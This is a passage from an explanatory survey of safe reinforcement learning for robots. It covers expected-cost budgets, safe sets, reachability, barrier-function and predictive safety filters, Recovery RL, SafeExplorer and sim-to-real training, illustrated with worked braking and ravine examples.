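Tran and colleagues point out that an owner eventually has to use one policy, not the average of all the policies from training. If the ravine robot's training stops after round 14, its final policy always takes the ledge and falls on 5% of trips. If training stops after round 15, the robot always takes the long way and earns 3 fewer points per trip than it could.

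Damping solves this by slightly rewarding the agent for being unpredictable. Suppose the ravine robot receives a bonus equal to the entropy of its choice, a standard measure of randomness. As the multiplier rises past 300, the robot then shifts away from the ledge gradually instead of abruptly. It takes the ledge on half of its trips at 300 and on 20% at about 328, where the multiplier settles with the same step size as before. Tran and colleagues also damp the multiplier itself, and their method works for problems with too many states to list in a table. In a test on an artificial problem, the damped version settled down while the undamped one kept swinging more widely.

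Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the swings continue and used them. They added the multiplier to the state, so the robot learns what to do for each of its values, and the multiplier keeps changing after training. At the ravine, the trained robot would take the ledge whenever the multiplier is below 300, which happens once every five rounds. They proved that this procedure chooses actions as the best policy would, even in problems where no fixed penalty works.

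This doesn't protect any particular trip. In 2022, Sootla and colleagues aimed to keep every run within its limit, not just the average, by adding a different number to the state, the budget left in the current run. A Safety Gym robot that has already used 20 of its 25 unsafe steps can then be more careful than one that has used none. At the ravine, a run either includes a fall or doesn't, so applying the 1% limit to each run allows no falls at all, and the robot always goes the long way.

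#### Keeping to the budget from the start

A robot can meet its budget in every training run only if it starts with some knowledge. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the designer has a rough model of the machine, a bound on the model's errors, and at least one policy that would be safe under every model within that bound. Its algorithm randomly draws plausible models and accepts a policy only if it stays within budget in all of them.

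Suppose three sampled models put the chance of a fall at 2%, 5% and 10%. To keep the risk at or below 1% even if the 10% model is right, the robot may take the ledge on at most 10% of trips. If the models converge on 5% as evidence accumulates, the share can rise to 20%. If the robot would learn too little from the policy with the best expected reward, the program requires it to collect more information, still within the budget. The team proved that with high probability every policy during training meets the limit on expected cost. The guarantee may require very many sampled models, though far fewer were enough in the experiments.

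Mestres and colleagues instead restrict how fast the expected cost may rise as the policy changes. A policy well under its budget can change freely, but the cost of one close to the limit may rise only slowly. They also calculated how many runs the robot needs before each update to ensure, with any probability the designer chooses, that a safe policy leads to another safe policy. A similar calculation ensures that a policy slightly over the limit recovers. The method can reuse data from earlier policies to reduce the number of new runs, but it may settle on a policy that isn't the best available.

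In both cases "safe" means that the expected cost is within the budget, so a ravine robot with either guarantee may still fall on its first trip.

#### Rare damage and late warnings

A strict budget also gives a robot few falls to learn from. At the permitted rate of one fall in 100 trips, about 37% of batches of 100 trips contain no falls and so make the ledge look harmless.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, raise this problem and also point out that a robot cannot tell from an expected total whether its current situation is about to end badly. A car 20 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 30 metres per second has not hit anything, so its cost so far is 0. But if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 56 metres to stop.

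A separately trained function therefore estimates how soon the current policy will break a limit. In its simplest form, it equals 0 if the policy will never break one, and otherwise γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. At ten steps a second, the car hits the wall at the eighth step, so with γ = 0.99 the function is already about 0.92. When an update that would raise the reward conflicts with one that would lower this risk, the program removes the conflicting part of each and combines what is left.

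In a simulated braking task, the resulting policy kept every tested state within the limits and on average came within about 1% of the best possible score. If neither the car's policy nor the world is random, the function is 0 only in states from which the car will never break a limit. Control engineers calculated such sets of states, without any learning, well before deep reinforcement learning.

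## 2005 to 2026: states the robot must never leave

A robot can keep to a damage budget and still crash on its first trip, because the budget limits only the average. Control engineers wanted a limit that holds at every moment, called a state-wise constraint. To get one, they calculate a safe set, which is a set of states where some available action always keeps the system inside the set. A safety filter then replaces any action that would lead out of it. Perkins and Barto's simulated arm worked in roughly this way in 2002, and in both cases the guarantee doesn't depend on how the learner chooses its actions.

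Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety. At the weakest, the system only encourages the robot to respect a limit, as penalties and caps on expected cost do. At the next level the limit holds with a chosen probability, and at the strongest it always holds. Safety filters are usually designed for one of the two stronger levels.

### Braking before a wall

Suppose a robot is d = 0.30 m from a wall and moving towards it at v = 1 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most a = 2 m/s². It needs v²/(2a) = 0.25 m to stop, so its margin is:

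h = d − v²/(2a) = 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 m

The states with h ≥ 0 form a safe set, because full braking keeps h constant until the robot stops. If h is negative, the robot will hit the wall whatever it does, even if it is still some way off. A limit on distance alone would miss this. At 1.2 m/s, for example, the same robot needs 0.36 m to stop, so it will hit a wall that is 0.30 m away.

The robot makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and the learner proposes to coast. After one step the distance would be 0.20 m and the speed still 1 m/s, so h would be −0.05 m. The filter therefore rejects the proposal. If the robot instead brakes at a rate of b for that step, the new margin is:

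h = −0.05 + 0.055b − 0.0025b²

This is at least 0 if b is at least about 0.95 m/s². The filter commands that much braking, the smallest change to the learner's action that keeps the robot in the safe set. If the learner had proposed braking at 1.5 m/s², the filter would have left that action unchanged. After braking at 0.95 m/s², the robot has no margin left, so the filter commands full braking until the robot stops.

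At the ravine, a strict safe set excludes the ledge because no action the robot takes there can rule out a fall. Heger's worst-case criterion does too. The robot therefore takes the long way.

### Reachability

A robot moving in a straight line has a simple formula for its margin, but most machines don't. In 2005 Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin published a general numerical method that treats safety as a game. The controller tries to keep the system away from danger, and an opponent, which stands for wind and model errors, tries to push it into danger. The value V of a state is the closest the system will come to danger if both sides play as well as they can. A negative V means the opponent can force a failure.

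To find V, a computer lays a grid over all the states and works as follows:

1. Give each grid point its current distance from danger.
2. For each point, find the action that leads to the best next value, assuming that the opponent responds in the most harmful way.
3. If that value is lower than the point's own, lower the point's value to match.
4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

The continuous version of this calculation is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, so engineers call the method Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. For the braking robot with no opponent, V equals the margin h. If the opponent can push the robot towards the wall with up to 0.5 m/s², the robot slows at only 1.5 m/s² in the worst case. Its stopping distance grows to 0.33 m, so a robot 0.30 m from the wall is outside the safe set.

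Gillula and Tomlin (2012) used reachability to protect a quadrotor that learned while following a target on the ground. Akametalu and colleagues (2014) added a way to learn from data how strong the disturbance could be. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) combined and extended this work. Its filter lets the learner act freely while V is positive. When V reaches 0, the filter applies the action that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance.

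The designer has to decide how strong the opponent may be. A bound set too high shrinks the safe set and restricts the learner, while one set too low makes the guarantee false. Fisac and colleagues estimated the bound with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a quantity at untested points with a margin of error that widens away from the data. They used it to predict the acceleration that their simple model of the quadrotor did not account for. At each state, the bound was the range that should contain this acceleration with 95% probability.

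#### Learning to fly from free fall

In the first experiment, a quadrotor started in mid-air with all the learned numbers in its controller set to zero. It had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m while following a target height that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The designers assumed disturbances of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction.

The untrained controller let the quadrotor drop. Near the floor the filter commanded full thrust, and the quadrotor slowed and hovered just above the ground. For a while the filter repeatedly overrode the learner's commands. After about 40 seconds the quadrotor climbed towards its target, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the target, without having crashed at any point.

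The interventions also slowed learning, because the algorithm learned from the results of its own commands and received little information about them while the filter was in control.

In a second flight, the quadrotor updated its disturbance bound as it flew. The first update used only 10 seconds of data and produced a safe set that was too large. A separate check used the latest measurements to calculate the probability that the current disturbance was within the bound, and switched to the safe controller when that probability got too low. This kept the quadrotor away from the ground until an update based on 20 seconds of data gave it a better bound.

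### When the guarantee fails

Fisac and colleagues tested the same check by turning on a fan that was not in the model. With the check, the quadrotor detected the mismatch and avoided the windy region near the floor. Without it, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly, even though its filter was working as designed.

The braking robot can fail in the same way. Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes achieve only 1.5 m/s². The filter calculates a margin of 5 cm, but the true margin is −3 cm, and the robot hits the wall at 0.32 m/s even if it brakes fully at once. If instead a faulty sensor overstates the distance by 6 cm, the robot is actually 0.24 m away and hits the wall at 0.2 m/s. The quadrotor experiments avoided most sensing problems because a motion-capture system in the room measured the vehicle's position and motion.

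However, the model doesn't have to be right everywhere. Fisac and colleagues proved that the safe controller can keep the system above any non-negative value of V if the disturbance bound is correct at all the states with exactly that value. Suppose the floor is wet only within 10 cm of the wall. A filter that always stops the robot 20 cm away keeps its guarantee because the robot never reaches the wet part. Checking this condition across a whole boundary takes too much computation to do in flight, so in their experiments they used a quicker check of the robot's current state, which gives only a local guarantee.

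Another problem is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points, and the 12 that described the helicopters in earlier research would need 10²⁴. In these experiments the safety calculation covered only height and vertical speed, and a separate controller kept the quadrotor level. Researchers can sometimes split a large system into smaller parts that barely affect one another, but many robots can't be split this way. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, described guaranteed safety during learning as an unsolved problem.

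### Enlarging the safe region

A learner can also use Gaussian processes to estimate how far it may safely go beyond what it has already tried. In 2015 Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, which tunes a machine's settings without trying any that might be unsafe. It starts from at least one setting the designer knows is safe, then tries only settings whose predicted safety, minus the margin of error, is still acceptable. Among these it gives priority to settings that could be the best or could show that further settings are safe.

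Suppose an operator wants to find the highest speed from which the robot can stop in 0.30 m. A test at 0.6 m/s leaves a margin of 0.21 m. The Gaussian process predicts a margin of 0.18 ± 0.05 m at 0.7 m/s and 0.11 ± 0.12 m at 0.9 m/s. The lowest plausible margins are 0.13 m and −0.01 m, so SafeOpt may try 0.7 m/s but not 0.9 m/s. After tests at 0.7 and 0.8 m/s, the prediction for 0.9 m/s might narrow to 0.10 ± 0.04 m, and SafeOpt could then try that speed. The robot can thus approach the true limit of about 1.1 m/s without hitting the wall.

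This works only if small changes in a setting have small effects and the margins of error are realistic. A patch of ice that matters only above 0.85 m/s would break the first assumption. At the ravine, SafeOpt has the same limitation as Schneider's cautious planner because the robot learns nothing about the ledge from trips along the long way, so it never tries the ledge.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used SafeOpt in 2016 to tune the controller of a real quadrotor. In 2017 they extended the idea from a few settings to a whole policy. They modelled how the system moves with a Gaussian process and used a Lyapunov function to find the states from which the policy would return the system to its resting point despite the model's uncertainty. The learner collected data inside this region, which improved the model and let the region grow. In simulation, the method trained a neural network to balance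 a pendulum without letting it fall. Fisac and colleagues pointed out that methods of this type guaranteed only a return to the resting point and didn't account for obstacles such as a floor.

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, learn a safe set for systems that involve chance. A state belongs to the set if some policy can keep the system inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. This is more flexible than a strict safe set. If one step is one trip at the ravine and ε is 5%, a robot may take the ledge on a single trip but not on ten in a row, because its chance of surviving all ten is only 60%.

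The program estimates these probabilities from recorded data, working backwards from the last step, and lowers them where it has little evidence. The designer must provide an initial safe set and a list of features that give the transition probabilities through a linear formula. The proof also requires separate data for each backward step and a set fixed in advance. In practice the program reuses the same data to keep enlarging its set, and Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover this.

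### Barrier functions

A filter that waits until the margin is gone has to brake hard at the last moment. A control barrier function avoids this by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. One version of the rule is:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state)

Here η (eta) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the margin the robot may use up in one step. For the robot at 0.30 m, the required braking is:

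| η | Share of the margin the robot may use in one step | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 0.95 m/s² |
| 0.5 | Half | 1.46 m/s² |
| 0 | None | 2.00 m/s² |

If h starts at or above 0, the rule keeps it there. At each step, the filter searches for the action closest to the learner's choice that satisfies the rule. For many machines, this search is a quadratic program, a standard problem that a computer can solve many times a second. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) traces the approach to earlier "barrier certificates", which engineers used to verify that a system avoids unsafe states. Control barrier functions made it possible to keep the system out of those states while it runs.

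The filter needs no grid, but the designer has to find a suitable h. If h were just the distance d, with η = 1, the robot could coast at full speed until it was 10 cm from the wall, where even full braking could not prevent a collision.

In 2019 Richard Cheng and colleagues used a barrier function to filter the actions of a reinforcement learning policy. A Gaussian process estimated the motion that the designer's model left out, and the filter allowed for the uncertainty in that estimate. The policy also took earlier corrections into account, so the filter gradually had less to correct. They tested the method in simulation on a pendulum and on a line of cars, where one car had to learn to keep its distance. The method stayed within the limits throughout training and learned faster than standard algorithms without a filter.

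A designer can also do without the filter by certifying every available action beforehand. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) uses a small library of controllers that each keep a hovering quadrotor inside the same safe set. Q-learning with a neural network chooses which controller to use. Because the safe set is the same for all of them, the learner can switch between them freely. As in Perkins and Barto's pendulum experiment, the learner can't use any manoeuvre that the library lacks.

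### Shields from logical rules

Some safety rules depend on the order of events, such as "after the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds". Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues presented a method that turns rules written in it into a filter, which they called a shield.

The designer provides the rules and a simplified finite-state model, which must cover everything the environment could do that affects safety. A program then treats the model as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the shield can always keep the learner from breaking the rules. The shield can either list the permitted actions before each choice or replace a forbidden action after the learner chooses it.

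One of their examples was a water tank. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, gains at most 2 litres a second when its valve is open, and loses at most 1 litre a second when the valve is closed. The valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. If it opens at 95 litres, the tank could overflow before the valve is allowed to close. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening above 94 litres or closing below 3.

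The learner can then look for the cheapest way to run the tank within these limits. Building the shield requires knowing which flow rates are possible, but not how likely each one is. The method works well for tanks, games and grids, but the description of a robot with many joints has to be simplified a great deal before its states fit in a finite model.

### Keeping a braking plan ready

Finding the whole safe set may be impossible, but a robot only needs to check that it can still stop safely after its next action. Predictive filters do this by searching in simulation for a plan that would bring the robot to a safe stop after the action. If the filter finds one, the robot can go ahead, because it can fall back on that plan.

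Suppose the learner proposes braking at 1 m/s² when the robot is 0.30 m from the wall. After one step, the robot would be 0.205 m from the wall and moving at 0.9 m/s. Full braking would then stop it in 0.2025 m, so the filter accepts the action with 2.5 mm to spare. It rejects coasting because the same simulation ends with the robot hitting the wall. The simulation must be long enough to include the stop, which takes another 0.45 seconds after the first step. A filter that simulated only three steps of 0.1 seconds would have to reject the braking action, because the simulation would end before the robot stopped.

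If the model is inexact, the designer can tighten the limits. Brunke and colleagues describe a method in which a second controller keeps the robot within a known distance of its planned path. If that distance is 3 cm, a plan that stops 3 cm before the wall is still safe.

Wabersich and Zeilinger developed filters that search for the best safe plan at every step. Bastani's model predictive shielding uses a fixed backup policy instead, which takes less computation but requires a good backup.

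#### Learning the model as well

Model predictive shielding assumes that the designer knows exactly how the machine will move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) replaced this exact model with a learned one. The designer provides a simple backup controller and a small safe region in which that controller is certain to keep the system. For each proposed action, a Gaussian process predicts the next state and then the states that would follow under the backup controller. Each prediction is a region that should contain the true state with very high probability. The robot may take the proposed action if all the predicted regions avoid danger and the last one lies inside the safe region.

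The small risks of error at each step add up. With a tolerance of 0.01% per step, a run of 1,000 steps is guaranteed at least a 90% chance of staying safe throughout. The proof also assumes that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are accurate and that its predictions follow a bell curve closely enough.

Goodall tested the method on ten simulated tasks. In one, a vehicle had to reach a target without touching an obstacle. The results after training, averaged over five runs, were:

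| Method | Return | Chance of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a self-adjusting multiplier | 34.2 | 0% |
| CPO | 15.3 | 93.9% |
| Model predictive shielding, with an exact model | −1.8 | 100% |
| Learned model with a backup controller | 22.9 | 100% |

The new method reached 100% on all ten tasks by the end of training, but it broke some limits early on, before the Gaussian process had enough data to estimate its uncertainty. Strict safety could also lower the score. In a task where a cart had to move at a target speed while balancing a pole, the method earned 30.7 points, compared with 152 for CPO, which stayed safe 98% of the time.

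The most revealing test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. The backup controller could keep it upright only in a small region around a standing pose, so the shield overrode the learner at every step. The robot never hopped forward, though it scored 100% for safety and collected the full bonus for staying upright.

A better backup policy gives the learner more room to move. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained one for a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a loop beneath a ceiling. The learned policy could rescue the quadrotor from 84% of the tested states, compared with 60% for a backup policy derived from equations. Close to the ceiling, the rates were 69.3% and 35.5%. Filters based on barrier functions and model predictive shielding also kept the quadrotor safe in every run, but they restricted its movement so much that it had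 to cut the loop short.

### A learned safety layer

All of these filters need a model with known limits on its errors. In 2018 Dalal and colleagues dropped that requirement for a filter that is easy to build and quick to run. They recorded a system taking arbitrary actions and trained a neural network to predict how each safety measurement, such as a temperature or a distance, changes with the next action. They assumed that the change is proportional to the action, although the proportion can differ from state to state. If at most one safety limit restricts the action at a time, a short formula gives the smallest correction needed to the learner's action.

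For the braking robot, the true margin after one step is −0.05 + 0.055b − 0.0025b². A network that learned only the part proportional to b would predict −0.05 + 0.055b and command braking of 0.91 m/s² instead of 0.95. The robot would end up 2 mm outside the safe set and hit the wall at about 9 cm/s, even with full braking from then on. A designer can compensate for small errors with a safety margin, but nobody has proved how large that margin must be.

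In simulated tasks with a ball and a spaceship, the layer prevented far more violations during training than penalties did. It required neither known equations for the system nor a grid.

### Recovery RL

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) also had the robot learn the backup policy and the rule for when it should take over. They wanted robots to learn from camera images, where an exact model or safe set is usually unavailable. One of their examples is a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it knocks the carton over, someone has to clean up before it can try again.

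The robot has two policies. The task policy tries to earn reward and ignores safety, while the recovery policy tries only to reduce risk. A third part, the safety critic, estimates the risk of each action:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

- c is 1 if the current state s already breaks a limit, and 0 otherwise.
- s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action that the robot will take there.
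- γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, Q_risk is the probability that the robot will ever break a limit.

If the task policy proposes an action whose risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Suppose the danger on the ledge comes from one loose rock that gives way 5% of the time, and γ is 1. With a 3% threshold, the recovery policy turns the robot back before it steps on the rock, so the robot has to learn to go the long way. With a 10% threshold, the robot takes the ledge every time. The threshold applies to each action separately, so no threshold makes the robot take the ledge on one trip in five.

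The safety critic needs examples of violations to learn to predict them. The team therefore collected some on purpose, for example by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle, and trained the critic and the recovery policy on this data first. Without this preparation the results were much worse. For one task, pulling a red block out from among others without knocking any over, 1,000 recorded steps were enough. The method still involves some early damage, although this happens under supervision and the team can choose a harmless setting for it.

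The team scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding 1 to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in six simulated tasks, and about three times higher on a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to move its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. Each method had only three runs on the physical robot.

Recovery RL does not formally guarantee safety. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the damage. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggested that a robot could call a person at such moments.

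The safe sets in this method come from failures. Thananjeyan's thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (2022), compared them with sets built from successes, where a robot treats a state as safe only if it has already completed the task from there. That set is small, and the robot enlarges it by exploring nearby while it can still get back. This approach has strong guarantees when the dynamics are known. Sets learned from failures are much larger, so the robot can move more freely but with less certainty that it will stay safe.

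### Learning while another controller intervenes

A filter also changes the data the robot learns from. Suppose the robot's policy is to coast towards the wall, and the filter brakes in time. If the learning algorithm treats the braking as the policy's own action, it misjudges the policy.

Recovery RL deals with this by relabelling. It records the action the task policy proposed, together with what happened after the recovery policy took over. The task policy then learns that coasting near a wall gets the robot stopped, as if the recovery policy were part of the environment. Without relabelling, the task policy kept proposing the same unsafe actions and rarely completed the block task.

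Relabelling suits Q-learning, which can use data from any source. PPO and similar algorithms assume that the current policy chose every action in the data. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) showed that interventions bias these algorithms' updates. The usual correction weights each action by the learner's probability of choosing it, divided by the recovery policy's. This doesn't work if the recovery policy always gives the same command in the same state, because that command has no probability density to divide by.

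SafeExplorer leaves the recovery policy's actions out of the policy update but still counts their consequences. If the learner coasts towards the wall and the rescue fails, the crash lowers the value of coasting. Daneshmand and colleagues proved that this removes the bias, provided the goal is to maximize the return that the learner and the recovery policy earn together. The learner also imitates the recovery policy, but only in rescues that succeeded.

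They tested the method on three simulated robots: a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. A recovery policy took over whenever the robot strayed too far from standing upright, and the permitted range widened as training went on. The table shows the average number of falls over all of training:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
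|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL, adapted to PPO | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

With CPO, the HalfCheetah and Ant robots fell about as rarely as with SafeExplorer, but both earned less reward. This test used a version of Recovery RL built on PPO, unlike the original design, so that all the methods would share the same learning algorithm.

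These figures leave out the falls that occurred while the recovery policies were learning. If all of those falls are counted against a single training run, SafeExplorer's advantage over PPO shrinks from 255 times fewer falls to 21 times fewer on HalfCheetah, from 43 to 2 on Ant, and from 21 to 2.8 on the Go1. The advantage grows again if several training runs share one recovery policy.

The Ant's recovery policy was the least reliable, completing 70% to 91% of its rescues in a separate test, compared with at least 97% for the other two robots. SafeExplorer still reached its target reward in all ten runs on Ant, while versions that didn't restrict imitation to successful rescues reached it in two at most. In the final tests after training, with the recovery policy switched off, the Ant trained with SafeExplorer fell 90 times on average, while one trained with ordinary PPO fell 939 times.

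A bad enough recovery policy can be worse than none. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, training with poor recovery policies caused about three times as many falls as training with no protection, and the robot didn't learn to walk. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before letting a learner depend on it.

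## 2018 to 2026: training in simulation and learning on real machines

Safety filters and recovery policies protect a robot while it explores. Most robot builders chose a simpler method, known as simulation-to-reality transfer. They let the robot explore, and crash, in a simulator, then copied the finished policy to the real machine. If the policy no longer explores once it reaches the hardware, the robot avoids damage from its own experiments. It may still need protection, because no simulator matches a real machine perfectly and the robot may have to keep learning after delivery.

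### Crashing in a simulator

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. Training took about 100 million time steps, which would have required at least 46 days of continuous operation on a real arm. A cluster of 100 processor cores simulated them in about 8 hours, with no risk of damaging a real arm.

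As in the helicopter work of 2001, the policy had to do well on average over many models, so that it couldn't exploit the errors in any single one. The simulator drew new values for 95 settings at the start of every attempt, a technique called domain randomisation. The mass of each arm segment, for example, could range from a quarter of its normal value to four times that value. Friction, sensor noise and the delay between actions also varied.

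| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised training, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomised training, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No randomisation, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The memory let the policy work out from the puck's first movements how heavy or slippery it was. The policy still succeeded 91% of the time when the team attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck. Success on the real arm depended most on varying the delay and adding sensor noise during training. It dropped to 29% with a fixed delay and to 25% with noise-free sensors.

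He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, report that around 2021 a simulator called Isaac Gym made training 100 to 1,000 times faster by running both the physics and the learning on one graphics processor. A year later, Rudin and colleagues trained a walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, using thousands of simulated copies of it. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for rough ground, and the policy then worked on the real robot.

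These results are the best argument that robots don't need safe exploration. By 2023 researchers typically trained RL agents mostly or entirely in simulation, where safety concerns were "minimal", according to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023).

A simulated robot can fall into the ravine thousands of times without damage, but the policy it learns depends on what the designer assumed about the ledge. Suppose the simulator picks the chance of a fall uniformly between 0% and 30%. The ledge is then worth 85 points on average, so the robot takes it. If the real chance is 28%, the real robot falls on more than one trip in four. Memory, which helped with the puck, doesn't help here because there is no warning before a fall.

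A more cautious designer can train the robot on the worst simulated versions. EPOpt, a 2017 algorithm that He and Xu describe, does this by applying conditional value at risk to a set of simulators. In the worst 10% of the simulated ravines, the chance of a fall averages 28.5%, so the ledge is worth 71.5 points and the robot goes the long way. If the real chance is 5%, the robot earns an average of 15 points less per trip than it would by taking the ledge.

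### What simulators get wrong

*Physical AI* (2026) points out that randomisation covers only the settings the designer chose to vary. Measuring the real machine doesn't always help, because different settings can produce the same movements. A 0.2 kg puck with a friction coefficient of 0.5 resists a slow push as much as a 0.1 kg puck with a coefficient of 1. A robot that has only pushed slowly can't tell them apart, but the heavier one does more damage if it hits something at the same speed.

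Other errors lie in the simulator's equations. In 2018 Jie Tan and colleagues found that randomisation alone did not make a gait learned in simulation work on a real four-legged robot. They first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors. *Crossing The Gap* (2020) criticises accounts of well-known successes, including OpenAI's work on robot hands, for understating how much engineering was needed.

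Touch and soft materials are especially difficult, according to He and Xu. Contact forces change quickly and depend on tiny surface features that robot models leave out. In a 2018 experiment, a policy trained on simulated cloth and then run on a real arm succeeded about 90% of the time at its easiest task, but 47% of the time at hanging cloth up and 40% at folding it diagonally. This gap between simulation and reality is a serious safety problem because a robot that presses too hard can damage itself or whatever it touches.

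He and Xu also graded the evidence for 185 published claims about transfer of all kinds, including transfer from one robot to another. In 145 cases the experiment isolated the effect of what was transferred, but only 15 of these also reported how much the results varied. They found no independent replications.

People are hard to simulate too. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) points out that an isolated training area doesn't solve this, because it probably contains no people either. Even a robot that was well prepared on delivery may face different conditions a year later, when its gears have worn or its owner has moved the furniture. *ActSafe* (2024) argues for learning in the real world partly because a robot can then keep adapting to such changes.

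Designers can combine simulation with real-world training. *Physical AI* describes a project in which training robots on a mixture of real demonstrations and simulated data raised average success on six real tasks from 45% to 83%. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested that a robot could learn about dangers in simulation and then explore more cautiously in the real world.

### Constraints during simulated training

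Even a policy that never explores on hardware has to stay within the hardware's limits. Designers of walking robots traditionally handled this by adding penalties to the reward function, which often had a dozen terms to balance by hand. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) replaced many of these terms with constraints, mainly to save engineers work, and tested the resulting policies on six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot.

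Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, found an even simpler way to do this. Their method, "constraints as terminations", reduces all future rewards whenever the simulated robot breaks a limit. The reduction δ (delta) is:

δ = p × (size of the violation / largest recent violation)

The designer sets p, the maximum reduction, for each limit. If the robot breaks several limits at once, the largest δ applies.

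For example, the motors of Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, should not exceed a torque of 3 newton-metres (N·m). Suppose a motor reaches 3.6 N·m, the largest recent violation was 1.2 N·m, and p is 0.25. Then δ = 0.25 × 0.6/1.2 = 0.125, and the robot loses an eighth of its current reward and of all later ones. After ten consecutive steps like this, about 26% of the later rewards is left. Rewards must never be negative, because the robot could then gain by breaking limits to shrink its future losses.

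The team set p to 1 for the most harmful events, such as hitting the ground with the body or a knee. For most other limits, p rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When p was 1 for every limit, the robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always breaks at least one of the more than 60 limits and so never receives a reward.

In simulation, the trained robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a more complicated constrained algorithm. The team then tested the policies on a real Solo-12, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles:

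| Training method | Obstacles crossed | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for following speed commands | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Speed commands treated as another constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| As in the first row, but posture rules also apply on obstacles | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The method in the second row crossed more obstacles but strained the motors more. Cameras in the room tracked the robot and supplied a map of the obstacles, so these results don't show how well the robot would do with its own sensors.

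At the ravine, a robot that falls with p = 1 loses all its future rewards. The ledge gains 15 points on average but carries a 5% chance of a fall, so the robot goes the long way if its future rewards are worth more than 300 points, which is also the break-even penalty. If it knows how many trips remain, it takes the ledge on the last four and goes the long way on all earlier ones.

### Lower torque until the robot has proved itself

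A policy from a simulator is most likely to misjudge the real machine in its first minutes there. Held and colleagues proposed that the robot should start with weak movements and earn the right to stronger ones. They assumed that a mistake does damage in proportion to the maximum torque allowed, which gives the rule:

p × T ≤ D

- p is the share of time steps in which the robot breaks a safety rule, such as tilting a full cup too far.
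- T is the torque limit.
- D is the amount of expected damage the designer will accept.

With D = 0.5, a robot that breaks the rule half the time may use up to 1 N·m, and one that breaks it 20% of the time may use up to 2.5 N·m. But p comes from the previous round, and both the new policy and the new torque limit could increase it. The algorithm therefore adds a safety margin to p for each. With the learning settings used in the tests, the first margin is about 13 percentage points. If the second adds 5, a measured p of 20% becomes 38%, and the torque limit drops from 2.5 to about 1.3 N·m. In simulation, the expected damage exceeded D when the team removed either margin.

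They also tested the method on a PR2, a research robot with two arms. After training in a simulator, it had to swirl a cup of almonds without spilling them. The real arm had much more friction than the simulated one, so the torque limit had to start at 1.8 N·m for the arm to move at all. With D set to 1.3, this starting limit would have been too high to stay within D if the robot had broken the rule more than 72% of the time. All three training runs stayed within D. In a separate comparison, the robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds in 8.3 minutes, compared with 18.2 without a torque limit.

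Engineers design the torque limit, although its value depends on how well the robot has learned. It also suits an arm better than a legged robot, which may need to push hard to keep from falling.

### Learning to walk on the real robot

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google project in which a real four-legged robot, a 12.7 kg Unitree A1, learned new ways of moving without a person standing by to pick it up. Like Recovery RL, the method switches between a learner and a recovery policy, but the designers wrote the switching rule themselves instead of training a safety critic.

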